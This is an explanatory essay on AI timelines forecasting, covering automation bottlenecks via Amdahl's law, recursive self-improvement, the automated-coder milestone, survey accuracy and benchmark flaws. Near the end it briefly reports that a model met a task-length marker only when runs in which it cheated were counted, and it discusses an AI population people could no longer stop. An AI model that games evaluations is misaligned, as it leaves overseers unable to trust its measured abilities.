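How evenly AI abilities seem to rise depends partly on how many abilities are listed. A list of ten broad abilities is easy to read, but each score is an average that can hide uneven performance within that ability. AI would look far more uneven on an American catalog of jobs with 232 work activities, or a European one with about 14,000 skills. The test also has to be hard enough that the best abilities don't reach the maximum score, or they will seem to stop improving while the others catch up.

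Researchers could start testing now whether AI abilities share one scale. They could hide each new model's score in one area, such as vision, and try to predict it from the model's scores in every other area. If the predictions were accurate, and remained so when developers changed their training methods, this would be good evidence for a common scale. It would be better evidence than a correlation across hundreds of models, because many of those models differ mainly in size.

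The hidden areas would need to include work that is hard to grade, such as managing a team or raising a difficult subject with a client. Researchers mostly test abilities that are easy to check, which are also the easiest for developers to train. Tests limited to these abilities will probably make AI's abilities look more closely linked than they are.

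## Whether automating the last tasks changes the pace

If AI gains abilities unevenly, people will still be doing some tasks long after AI can do most tasks. A threshold that requires AI to do everything, such as full automation of labor, is still useful to forecast if the pace of change rises sharply when AI takes over the last few tasks. It is much less useful if going from 99% of tasks to 100% affects the pace about as much as going from 98% to 99%.

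### How the last tasks hold back the rest

Suppose a job takes a person 100 days, and AI can do 90 days' worth of it a thousand times as fast. The AI finishes its part in 0.09 days, but the person still needs 10 days for the rest, so the whole job goes only about ten times as fast. Making the AI a million times as fast would save less than 0.1 days more.

In general, if AI does a share f of the work s times as fast, its part takes f/s of the original time, and the person's part still takes 1 − f:

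speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much extra processors will speed up a program.

| Share of the work AI does (f) | Speed-up if AI is 1,000 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 5 |
| 99% | 91 | 9 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 10 |

If AI is 1,000 times as fast as people, automating the last 1% makes the job go 11 times as fast as before. If AI is only 10 times as fast, the same step adds 9%. The speed-up from automating whatever is left is:

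final step = 1 + (s − 1) × (1 − f)

Full automation makes the pace jump only when AI is already far faster than people at the work it has taken over. A 1,000-fold speedup is less far-fetched than it sounds, because a company with enough chips can run many copies of an AI at once if it can divide up the work.

Some delays have nothing to do with people, though. A research project might involve 80 days of human work and 20 days of waiting for a model to train. If AI does 99% of the human work a thousand times as fast, the project takes 20.9 days. If AI does all of it, the project takes 20.1 days. Automating the last 1% hardly changes the pace here, because training already takes up most of the remaining time.

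### When people move to the remaining tasks

The first table assumes that the work AI can't do gets no extra people. A company would probably move some of the staff whose work AI had taken over. Suppose 90 of its 100 employees did that work and 10 did the rest. If the 90 join the 10 and are just as good at the job, the remaining work has ten times as many people and might take a tenth of the time. The formula becomes:

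speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f)² + f/s)

| Share of the work AI does | AI 1,000 times as fast, staff stay | AI 1,000 times as fast, staff move | AI 10 times as fast, staff move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 92 | 10 |
| 99% | 91 | 917 | 10 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

The company gets most of the benefit before full automation. Even with very fast AI, automating the last 1% of tasks adds only 9%. This is the most favorable case, because a programmer may be poor at choosing research questions, and ten people can't always make one difficult decision ten times as fast as one.

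The result also depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work. The formulas above correspond to a value of 0.5. Demirer and colleagues' estimate for software, 0.25, makes bottlenecks more severe:

speed-up = (f × s⁻³ + (1 − f) × h⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here h is how much faster people do the remaining work. If nobody displaced by AI moves to that work, h is 1, and AI that is 1,000 times as fast speeds up the whole job about 2-fold at 90% automation and 5-fold at 99%. Nearly all the gain then comes with the last 1%. If everyone displaced moves successfully, the speedups are 22-fold and 450-fold. Whether there is a jump therefore depends on whether displaced people move to the remaining work, as well as on the AI.

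The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to whole economies in 2017. When tasks can't easily replace one another, the ones that improve slowly can hold back growth, however cheap the others become. They also derived conditions under which automation could make growth accelerate or even explode.

The last tasks to be automated will probably be hard to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time at some software engineering tasks that would take a person years or decades, provided they are easy to verify and need few new ideas. It predicts 90% reliability only on tasks that would take hours or days. People would then be left to judge unclear results and decide what to try next, and few displaced programmers may be good at that.

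### AI that improves AI

AI research differs from most jobs because it produces better AI, which can speed up further research. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine smarter than people could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show why it might not. They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability. Better algorithms can make the next improvement easier or harder to find. They also make AI more capable, so it can help more with the search. The combined effect is:

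E = a + b × c

All three quantities on the right are percentage responses to a 1% increase:

- a is the change in the amount of improvement per year when efficiency rises and AI's capability stays the same.
- b is the change in the amount of improvement per year when AI's capability rises.
- c is the change in AI's capability when efficiency rises.

If E is above 1, progress speeds up even with no additional researchers or computing power.

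The cut-off is 1 because, when efficiency doubles, the yearly improvement must also double to keep the percentage growth rate the same. If E is 0.8, the yearly improvement rises only 1.74-fold, so the growth rate falls by 13%. If E is 1.2, it rises 2.3-fold, so the growth rate rises by 15% and the next doubling takes 13% less time. If the first doubling took a year and E stayed at 1.2 forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. E would fall long before then because some input would run short.

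In industries from farming to semiconductors, a is well below 1 because ideas get harder to find. Whether AI progress accelerates would therefore depend on how much AI helps with its own research. Cunningham and colleagues list inputs that might limit this help, including human judgment, data, and chips for experiments.

E could pass 1 while people were still doing part of the research, or stay below 1 after AI had taken over all of it. When E passed 1, growth would stop slowing and begin to speed up, but gradually at first, so nobody would see a jump. A feedback loop can therefore transform AI even if automating the last task matters no more than automating earlier ones, unless human labor is the main constraint on the loop.

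An acceleration might also be narrow. AI could become much better at improving algorithms without improving nearly as much at other valuable work, so even a clear jump in the pace of AI research wouldn't establish when transformative AI will arrive.

### The automated coder

If the feedback argument is right, the AI to watch for is one that can do AI research, even if it can't nurse patients or drive trucks. Some forecasters therefore use narrower thresholds than AGI. The AI Futures Project, which publishes regular forecasts of AI progress, starts with the automated coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines this threshold as the point where the leading AI company would give up its human programmers rather than AI help with coding if it had to choose, though it might still do best by keeping both.

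The automated coder is a compromise between the two framings. Like a capability milestone, it concerns one kind of work and has a fairly definite test. But the forecasters chose it because they expect it to speed up progress in everything else, as a general threshold is usually expected to do. They go on to forecast "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If automating coding barely speeds up research, the automated coder will still matter to programmers, but it will be a poor basis for forecasting more general capabilities.

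AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and the August update give these median dates for the automated coder:

| Forecaster | Before April 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | 10th to 90th percentile in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
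| Brendan Halstead | – | – | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |

The August dates assume that companies go as fast as technically possible. Some of the earlier shift in dates happened because Kokotajlo, in April, cut the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

By August, the three forecasters preferred to extrapolate "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes an AI company's software engineers. In their simplest version, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 now and 20 at the automated coder milestone, with uplift minus 1 doubling every five months. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. The milestone would therefore arrive 21 months after August 2026, in May 2028.

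The starting uplift is very uncertain. A METR study found uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in an internal survey. Starting from 1.04 would move the date to spring 2030, and starting from 4 would move it to September 2027. Raising the final uplift from 20 to 32, the median in the group's full model, would delay the date by less than four months. The forecast therefore depends much more on how useful AI is now than on exactly where the milestone is set.

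A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's page raised a more basic objection, that making programmers faster doesn't show that a company can do without them. Amdahl's law supports this objection. Even if AI did its part instantly, a 20-fold speed-up would leave people doing 5% of the original work, and the company might produce nothing if it fired them. Someone replied that the transition is continuous, with AI already taking over more and more of the work, so the speed-up is a reasonable guide to how close AI is to doing all of it.

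The AI Futures Project's full model builds in much the same expectation. In the model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows a curve that doesn't level off before 100%, because the group thinks people won't always be better at some important tasks. A separate setting controls whether AI learns the hardest tasks soon after the others or much later. The model can therefore show what follows from a long wait for the last tasks, but the forecasters have to choose how long the wait is.

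The pace also depends on how much AI helps with research before full automation. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because the forecasters now expected less help from partly automated research.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters, while the AI Futures Project's model has 33. It criticizes the larger model because changing one assumption about time horizons could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's milestone leaves out the last 1% of research. If AI were 1,000 times as fast as people, automating that 1% could still make research 11 times faster than it was at the milestone, based on the first table.

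### A self-sufficient AI population

Cotra's self-sufficient AI population is another compromise. It describes a concrete outcome, like a capability milestone, but is as broad as a general threshold because the AI systems would have to do the research and all the physical work needed for their own production, with no people left.

The last tasks would determine whether a population of AI systems could survive without people. If AI did 99.9% of the work of making chips but couldn't repair one essential machine, and no people were left to repair it, production would stop when that machine broke down. The AI systems would then last only until their existing chips wore out. The world might look much the same just before and just after AI learned to make the repair, but people could no longer stop AI by withholding it.

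The threshold also depends on deployment. AI might be able to maintain power plants and still fail Cotra's test because people hadn't given it the robots to do so. In Planned Obsolescence, she calls this a feature, because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical obstacles would delay this by more than a couple of years once AI could do the work. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that adoption is slow would expect a longer delay, though AI companies are more eager to automate than most firms.

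Her definition doesn't include faster AI progress, although she expects a self-sufficient population to produce it. A forecaster could therefore use her milestone without accepting the feedback argument. But the milestone would come too late to serve as a warning of automated research, which could begin while people were still building every power plant.

### The evidence so far

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its AI, Claude, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. The company found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

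If the work Claude led had taken no time, and people had done the rest at their old speed, research would have gone only 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. AI's share of the work can therefore rise a lot while research speeds up only modestly. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners reconsider long timelines if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. By the same calculation, automating half would at most double the speed of research unless AI also helped with the other half.

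METR gave a higher estimate in November, that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. It said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate wouldn't be surprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, the AI Futures Project infers in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is more than 1.35, so if both figures are right, AI must also be speeding up the work that people lead. METR's range also includes a much smaller acceleration, which would be easier to reconcile with what Anthropic found.

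The AI Futures Project's forecasters all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Such an AI could presumably also code, so the group would probably now give earlier dates for the automated coder than it did in August.

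In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described a fast internal pace.

Tests of whether AI can do research alone give mixed results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar outcome. This is consistent with AI doing most of the work but failing at an essential part, though two papers are too few to show how often that happens. Researchers may also judge other approaches to their own questions harshly.

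Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which Halstead cites in the AI Futures Project's August update, suggest that judgment may not be the last part of research to be automated. Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth trying. But P-Zero used tasks with verifiable answers, and much of the difficulty in research comes from not knowing whether an answer is right.

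Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that the feedback loop could sustain itself only if each one-point rise in Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, the gain had been about 9% per point, though it was rising. The index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so a year's rise would make research about 8 times as productive at 15% per point, and about 3.6 times as productive at 9%.

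The 9% is based partly on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, and those reports differ widely. METR's November estimate came two months later and suggests that the loop may be getting stronger. It doesn't show that the loop sustains itself, because a company that is also buying more chips can speed up even if the loop doesn't.

### Telling a jump from a smooth rise

The clearest evidence would be a record of how fast research moves and what share of it AI does. If the rise were smooth, the pace would climb steadily with AI's share, and automating the last few percent would add little. If there were a jump, the pace would rise only modestly until AI did nearly everything, then multiply within months of people becoming unnecessary. A modest speed-up at 90% automation is weak evidence against a jump, because severe bottlenecks would produce the same modest speed-up before a jump.

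Some observations could help to tell the two apart before AI takes over the last tasks:

| What to observe | A jump is more likely if | A smooth rise is more likely if |
|---|---|---|
| AI's speed at work it already does | It is hundreds of times as fast as people | It is only several times as fast |
| Staff whose work AI takes over | Few of them can help with what is left | They speed up what is left |
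| What projects spend most of their time waiting for | Human decisions | Training runs, chips or data |
| Projects that AI does alone | They fail, while AI with a little human help does very well | They go almost as well as projects with human help |

The AI Futures Project has given more weight to delays that full automation wouldn't remove. Its August update added the time companies need to train a new model before they benefit from better algorithms, which somewhat slowed the progress it forecasts after the automated coder. Halstead also allowed a 25% chance that unknown delays of this kind would make the step from the automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI take at least six months. But he noted that the model leaves out AI speeding up chip design and production, which could shorten a long wait.

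AI companies hold most of the data that outsiders would need to check whether research is speeding up by more than extra staff and chips would explain. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. A company could also give the same problems to AI alone and to AI with human researchers, with equal computing power, and repeat the comparison with each new model.

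## How the two kinds of forecast have held up

People have been forecasting both general thresholds and specific abilities for long enough to review the results. Forecasts of specific abilities are easier to grade because AI has already reached many of the milestones. It has not reached high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and people disagree about whether it has reached AGI. Readers can still check whether a threshold forecast stays the same when there is no new evidence and when the question is reworded.

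### How far the survey dates have moved

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, using mostly the same questions. It announced the latest results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio reports the main figures in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| When researchers answered | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation of labor by |
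|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

For the latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The sample probably underrepresents researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in those venues. AI Impacts released the results in September 2026, but the respondents had answered in December 2024, before GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.6 existed.

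Forecasters should change their dates in response to news, but the direction of the change should be hard to guess in advance, because anyone who expects to give an earlier date next year already has a reason to give it now. If nothing else changes, each year that passes without HLMI should push the date slightly later. Instead, the HLMI date has moved earlier three times in a row, by 1, 13 and 5 years. This suggests the researchers keep underestimating progress, although three revisions are not many, and the largest came just after ChatGPT had surprised a lot of people at once.

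The forecast date for full automation of labor has been much less steady. It moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in little more than a year. It is hard to think of any development in AI between 2016 and 2022 that would justify the first change.

Earlier forecasters tended to predict that human-level AI was about the same number of years away, no matter when they were writing. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when it would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts, and current predictions closely resembled ones that had already failed.

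In his June 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander mentions a similar observation called Platt's Law, which holds that transformative AI is always about 30 years away. He suggests that people pick a distance that sounds reasonable, whatever year it is. The recent surveys don't fit this pattern, at least for HLMI. Researchers put it 45 years away in the 2016 survey, 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024, so the estimated wait has shrunk much faster than time has passed.

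### How the wording changes the date

The answers to the two survey questions can't both be right. If machines can do every task, as HLMI requires, they can do every occupation, so the 50% date for full automation of labor should be no later than the one for HLMI. Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, thinks the 69-year gap in the 2023 results makes no sense. The gap was still 56 years in the latest survey.

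Alexander thinks many respondents had never considered the question and made up an answer on the spot. They might be experts in computer vision or robot arms without any model of when machines will do everything. The question about full automation also came after questions about particular occupations, which may have made people think of specific obstacles.

Smaller changes to a question also affect the forecast. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that AI Impacts asks some people for the year in which the chance of an event will reach a given level, and others for the chance that it will happen by a given year. The answers should match, but in 2016, researchers asked when there would be a 50% chance that AI could classify images said 2020, while those asked for the chance by 2026 also said 50%. Sarma and colleagues report that framing effects like this can shift a date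 by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

The method of combining answers has a similar effect. For full automation of labor, the median answer Grace and colleagues received in 2016 was 100 years, or 2116, but the averaged curve behind the headline figure didn't reach 50% until 2138.

One response is to give a range instead of a single year. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the questions about tasks and occupations, and finds a 20% chance that automating all of them will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range shows the uncertainty better than a median does, but it doesn't remove the contradiction, because it combines two incompatible sets of answers. A 55-year range is also little help to someone with a ten-year budget.

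### Metaculus and the expert panels

Metaculus has two popular questions about AGI, both of which require a single system to pass several tests.

| | "Weakly general" AI | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test | Pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound |
| Exams | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics and interpret ambiguous sentences | Average 90% on expert questions across many subjects, with at least 75% in each |
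| Other skills | Learn to play an old video game | Solve programming interview problems and assemble a model kit |
| Median date on July 26, 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The dates are from Metaculus's list of AGI questions. About 1,800 people had answered the first question and 1,900 the second. Either event could happen long before machines can do every task. GPT-4 met the SAT standard in 2023, so the 2028 date depends mainly on the remaining tests and on somebody giving them all to the same system.

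Metaculus forecasters can update at any time, which is an advantage, but they have sometimes done so erratically. By Alexander's account, the forecast date for the "weakly general" question started at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3 came out in 2020, and then rose by about 15 years for no obvious reason. It fell again in April 2022, further than before, after Google described a new language model called PaLM, even though PaLM mostly confirmed what researchers already suspected, that adding computing power would keep improving language models. One of the site's top forecasters complained that the community had been "wildly out of line with progress in the field beforehand". The date barely moved when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

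The forecast dates for the two questions have mostly moved together. Forecasters may be tracking AI progress in general, as a supporter of the threshold framing would hope, or they may be adjusting both dates whenever their overall feeling about AI changes, without looking closely at the tests.

In June 2026, the forecasts that AI Digest collected from Metaculus and Manifold put the chance of AGI at 27% before 2028, 49% before 2030, 68% before 2035 and 77% before 2040. The probability rises quickly and then flattens, so these forecasters think AGI will probably come soon, but could take a very long time if it doesn't. Giving only the median date of about 2030 would leave out that second possibility.

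The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people forecast, gets much later dates from its panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of forecasting all sorts of events). The institute surveyed the panel in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median panelist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

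The panel's definition explains part of the difference. It requires AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is harder than passing the Metaculus tests. The panel's 2050 date also makes its forecast sound earlier than it is, because the date assumes that AGI arrives by 2100. The panel put the chance of arrival by 2100 at 80%, and the chance of arrival by 2050 under that assumption at 50%. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40%.

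Panelists are also partly forecasting what other panelists will think. When the Institute launched the panel, it asked experts what share of the panel would later say that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario by 2030. The average answer was 23%, which the Institute's first report presented as a 23% probability of rapid progress. After criticism, the Institute changed the wording, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel. The two figures can be very different, because someone could be certain that 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario and that those panelists will be wrong.

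The Institute's panel also forecast a specific ability, METR's 80% time horizon. The best AI's horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began on April 20. For the end of 2026, the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5, almost exactly what METR's original trend of doubling every 207 days gives. Doubling every four months would give 6.4 hours. The original trend would reach 8 hours in September 2027, but the median expert didn't expect that until 2030, while the superforecasters said 2028. Unless the experts expected progress to slow sharply, their two answers were inconsistent. We can see this because both questions used the same scale, and we can check the first answer at the end of 2026.

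A much smaller poll shows how much earlier the date can be under a different definition. In October 2026, the website Cybernews asked 103 researchers when AI would do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said it already could, and another 43.7% expected it within five years. Most of the AI Impacts respondents, who were given another definition, put the event decades away. About half of the Cybernews respondents also thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is too small to support strong conclusions about researchers in general.

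### How forecasts of specific abilities turned out

The AI Impacts survey of 2016 also asked about 32 specific milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. Alexander graded the forecasts in June 2023. The researchers had expected six milestones too early and six too late, usually by only a few years. They had expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 2023, and it did. Only one milestone, beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the range they had been 90% sure of.

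In summer 2022, AI Impacts asked about the same 32 milestones again. By June 2023, AI had reached nine of them earlier than the new forecasts, and none later. All of the new forecasts were for 2024 or later, so no milestone could have been late by then, and the result makes the forecasts look worse than they were.

Other results from the 2022 survey are harder to excuse:

- In eight of the nine cases, the researchers had given less than a 10% chance of AI succeeding so soon.
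- They expected AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program had already done so in 2019.
- ChatGPT met five of the milestones about three months after the survey, and the researchers had expected these to take between four and ten years.
- The order in which they expected AI to reach the milestones had almost nothing to do with the actual order. The correlation was between 0.1 and 0.2.

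The last result matters most for the capability framing, since people use that framing to learn which abilities will come first. The test was also harsh, because it covered only a few months.

Alexander suspects that the first survey was partly lucky. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical forecast date for a milestone moved three years later, so the researchers seem to have fallen about halfway between predicting a fixed year and predicting a fixed number of years away. In 2016, "about six years away" happened to be right for many milestones. By 2022, some of the same milestones were a few months away, and "about six years" was badly wrong.

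Felton (2024) reports in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* that in 2023 the researchers instead expected 21 of the 32 milestones to come earlier than they had forecast fourteen months before.

The largest error may turn out to be in mathematics. The 2016 respondents did not expect AI to prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal until 2066, and the 2022 respondents expected it in 2037. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web. If mathematicians accept even a few as good enough for a top journal, the 2016 forecast was about 40 years too late. The 2016 respondents also expected robots to fold laundry as well as the best humans by 2021, which was too early.

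Forecasts in a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute erred in the same direction as those in the 2022 survey. Superforecasters and AI experts predicted AI's scores on several tests, and the institute checked their predictions in 2025 in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the results AI achieved.

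| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters did worse, although they are better at forecasting most things. But someone who underestimated how fast language models would improve would get all four forecasts wrong, so the results are closer to one large mistake than to four independent ones.

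Forecasters underestimated AI again on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of problems from programming competitions. They expected a score of 14%, and AI reached 33%.

Metaculus forecasts on AI questions have been better than guessing. In data that Alexander cites, the forecaster Vasco Grilo compared the site's forecasts on yes-or-no questions with a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened. The forecasts beat the formula by 0.88 points on 56 AI questions, compared with 1.25 points on all 1,373 questions. Metaculus users may know less about AI than about other subjects, or the AI questions may have been harder.

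Some forecasts have overestimated the pace of progress. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, with figures for many points along the way. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group's own review, found that the quantities it could measure had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

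Readers can use an error like this to correct the rest of the forecast. The scenario has AI outperforming the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, that would take 35 months, until March 2028. This correction assumes that the first year's error will persist, but progress may have sped up since. A forecast of only "AGI by 2027" doesn't allow even this rough adjustment, because it includes no figures for 2025.

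Whether forecasts were too early or too late has therefore depended on the forecaster. Surveyed researchers and tournament forecasters mostly expected AI to gain intellectual abilities later than it did. The AI Futures Project, whose members already believed that AI would soon transform the world, expected these abilities somewhat too soon. Forecasting specific capabilities didn't prevent either group's errors, but it allowed both groups to see them within a few years.

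### When a test result isn't the ability

Most of these forecasts were about scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items. A forecaster can predict a score correctly and still be wrong about what AI can do.

One problem is that a benchmark can become too easy. Sarma and colleagues say that leading benchmarks often become saturated within two years of release, meaning the best systems score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, took fourteen months. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, the website QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and that Epoch AI, which runs the test, had declared it saturated. Anyone who had used this benchmark to make a forecast for 2028 would learn nothing more from it.

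Test items also leak into the text that companies train AI on, so a high score can partly reflect memory. Sarma and colleagues say that researchers have found items from widely used tests in training data, and suggest keeping some questions secret or writing new ones every month.

Benchmarks for specific capabilities can be faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that companies long used to advertise their models' coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that its models often failed. According to The Decoder, OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

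That is about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole set. If their tests accepted only the intended solution, an AI that fixed every problem properly in its own way would score about 84%. *AI 2027* had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached about 75%. The faults make it hard to say how wrong the scenario was about coding, because an AI with a higher score might have been a better programmer or might have remembered more of the answers.

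A score also depends on the software around the AI. In ARC-AGI-3, the AI must work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. People can solve all of the games, but when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, no leading model scored above 1%. On September 3, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it.

The ARC Prize Foundation published both figures in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The lower one used the foundation's standard harness, the program that passes information between the game and the AI. The higher one used a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage what its model keeps in view during a long game. Because the standard harness is the same for every model, the lower figure is the fairer comparison with other models, such as Claude Opus 5, which scored about 30% in July. The higher figure may be closer to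 what a customer could achieve with the same features.

If someone had asked in March whether any AI would score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026, the answer would now depend on the harness specified in the question. A well-written question would also include the test version and who must run it. Even then, a yes would not show that an AI could learn an unfamiliar job the way it learned an unfamiliar game. The ARC Prize Foundation says it is not claiming Astra is AGI.

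These problems also affect general thresholds, since Metaculus's AGI questions include exam scores. They may do more damage there, because one unreliable test can delay or advance the date for "AGI" as a whole, while an unreliable coding benchmark deprives a forecaster of only one measure of coding.

### Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI

In March 2025, Anthropic made one of the boldest threshold forecasts. It told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI", which would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. The forecast had no criteria for judging whether it had come true, so Redwood Research tried to supply some in the autumn of 2025.

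From Anthropic's description, Redwood Research inferred that powerful AI should be able to do three things:

- It could do virtually all of the work of AI research and development, at least as fast as people do it now.
- In most scientific fields, it could do virtually all of the research work at a given company that doesn't require someone to be physically present.
- It could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

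If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed. Redwood Research thought the first was the easiest to judge, at least for people inside AI companies.

To work out what should happen earlier if Anthropic's forecast was right, Redwood Research took the schedule from *AI 2027*, adjusted it for where AI stood in October 2025, and compressed it so that powerful AI arrived in March 2027. METR's time horizons can help check these earlier milestones, but Redwood Research guessed that AI would do worse on a company's own engineering work than on METR's tasks, and halved METR's figures to allow for this.

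| Marker date | AI usually succeeds at engineering tasks lasting | Speed-up of research engineers | Evidence on task length, after halving METR's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | One day | 1.8 times | Claude Mythos Preview: at least 8 hours |
| June 2026 | Two weeks | Almost 3 times | GPT-5.6 Sol: between 5.5 and 135 hours |
| September 2026 | Many months | 5 times | GPT-6 Astra: about 20 hours |
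| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | – | – |

AI roughly met the first marker for task length on time. GPT-5.6 Sol meets the June marker of two weeks, or 80 hours, only if METR counts the runs in which the model cheated. Astra, released in September, is two doublings short of the June marker and much further from the September one. At one doubling every four months, AI would meet the June marker in about May 2027, eleven months late. All these comparisons rely on a rough conversion, and Astra's figure comes from a third-hand report.

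The speed-up is even harder to determine. Anthropic's employees reported an average speed-up of 4, which would put the company between the June and September markers, while METR's figure of at most 1.2 would not meet even the March marker.

AI does not seem to have met the December marker, since Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's research in August and people were still in charge of that research in November. Redwood Research's timeline also included a marker for October or November, when AI would usually complete huge software projects that are easy to check. AI seems to have come close, since Redwood Research later wrote that AI could often complete such projects.

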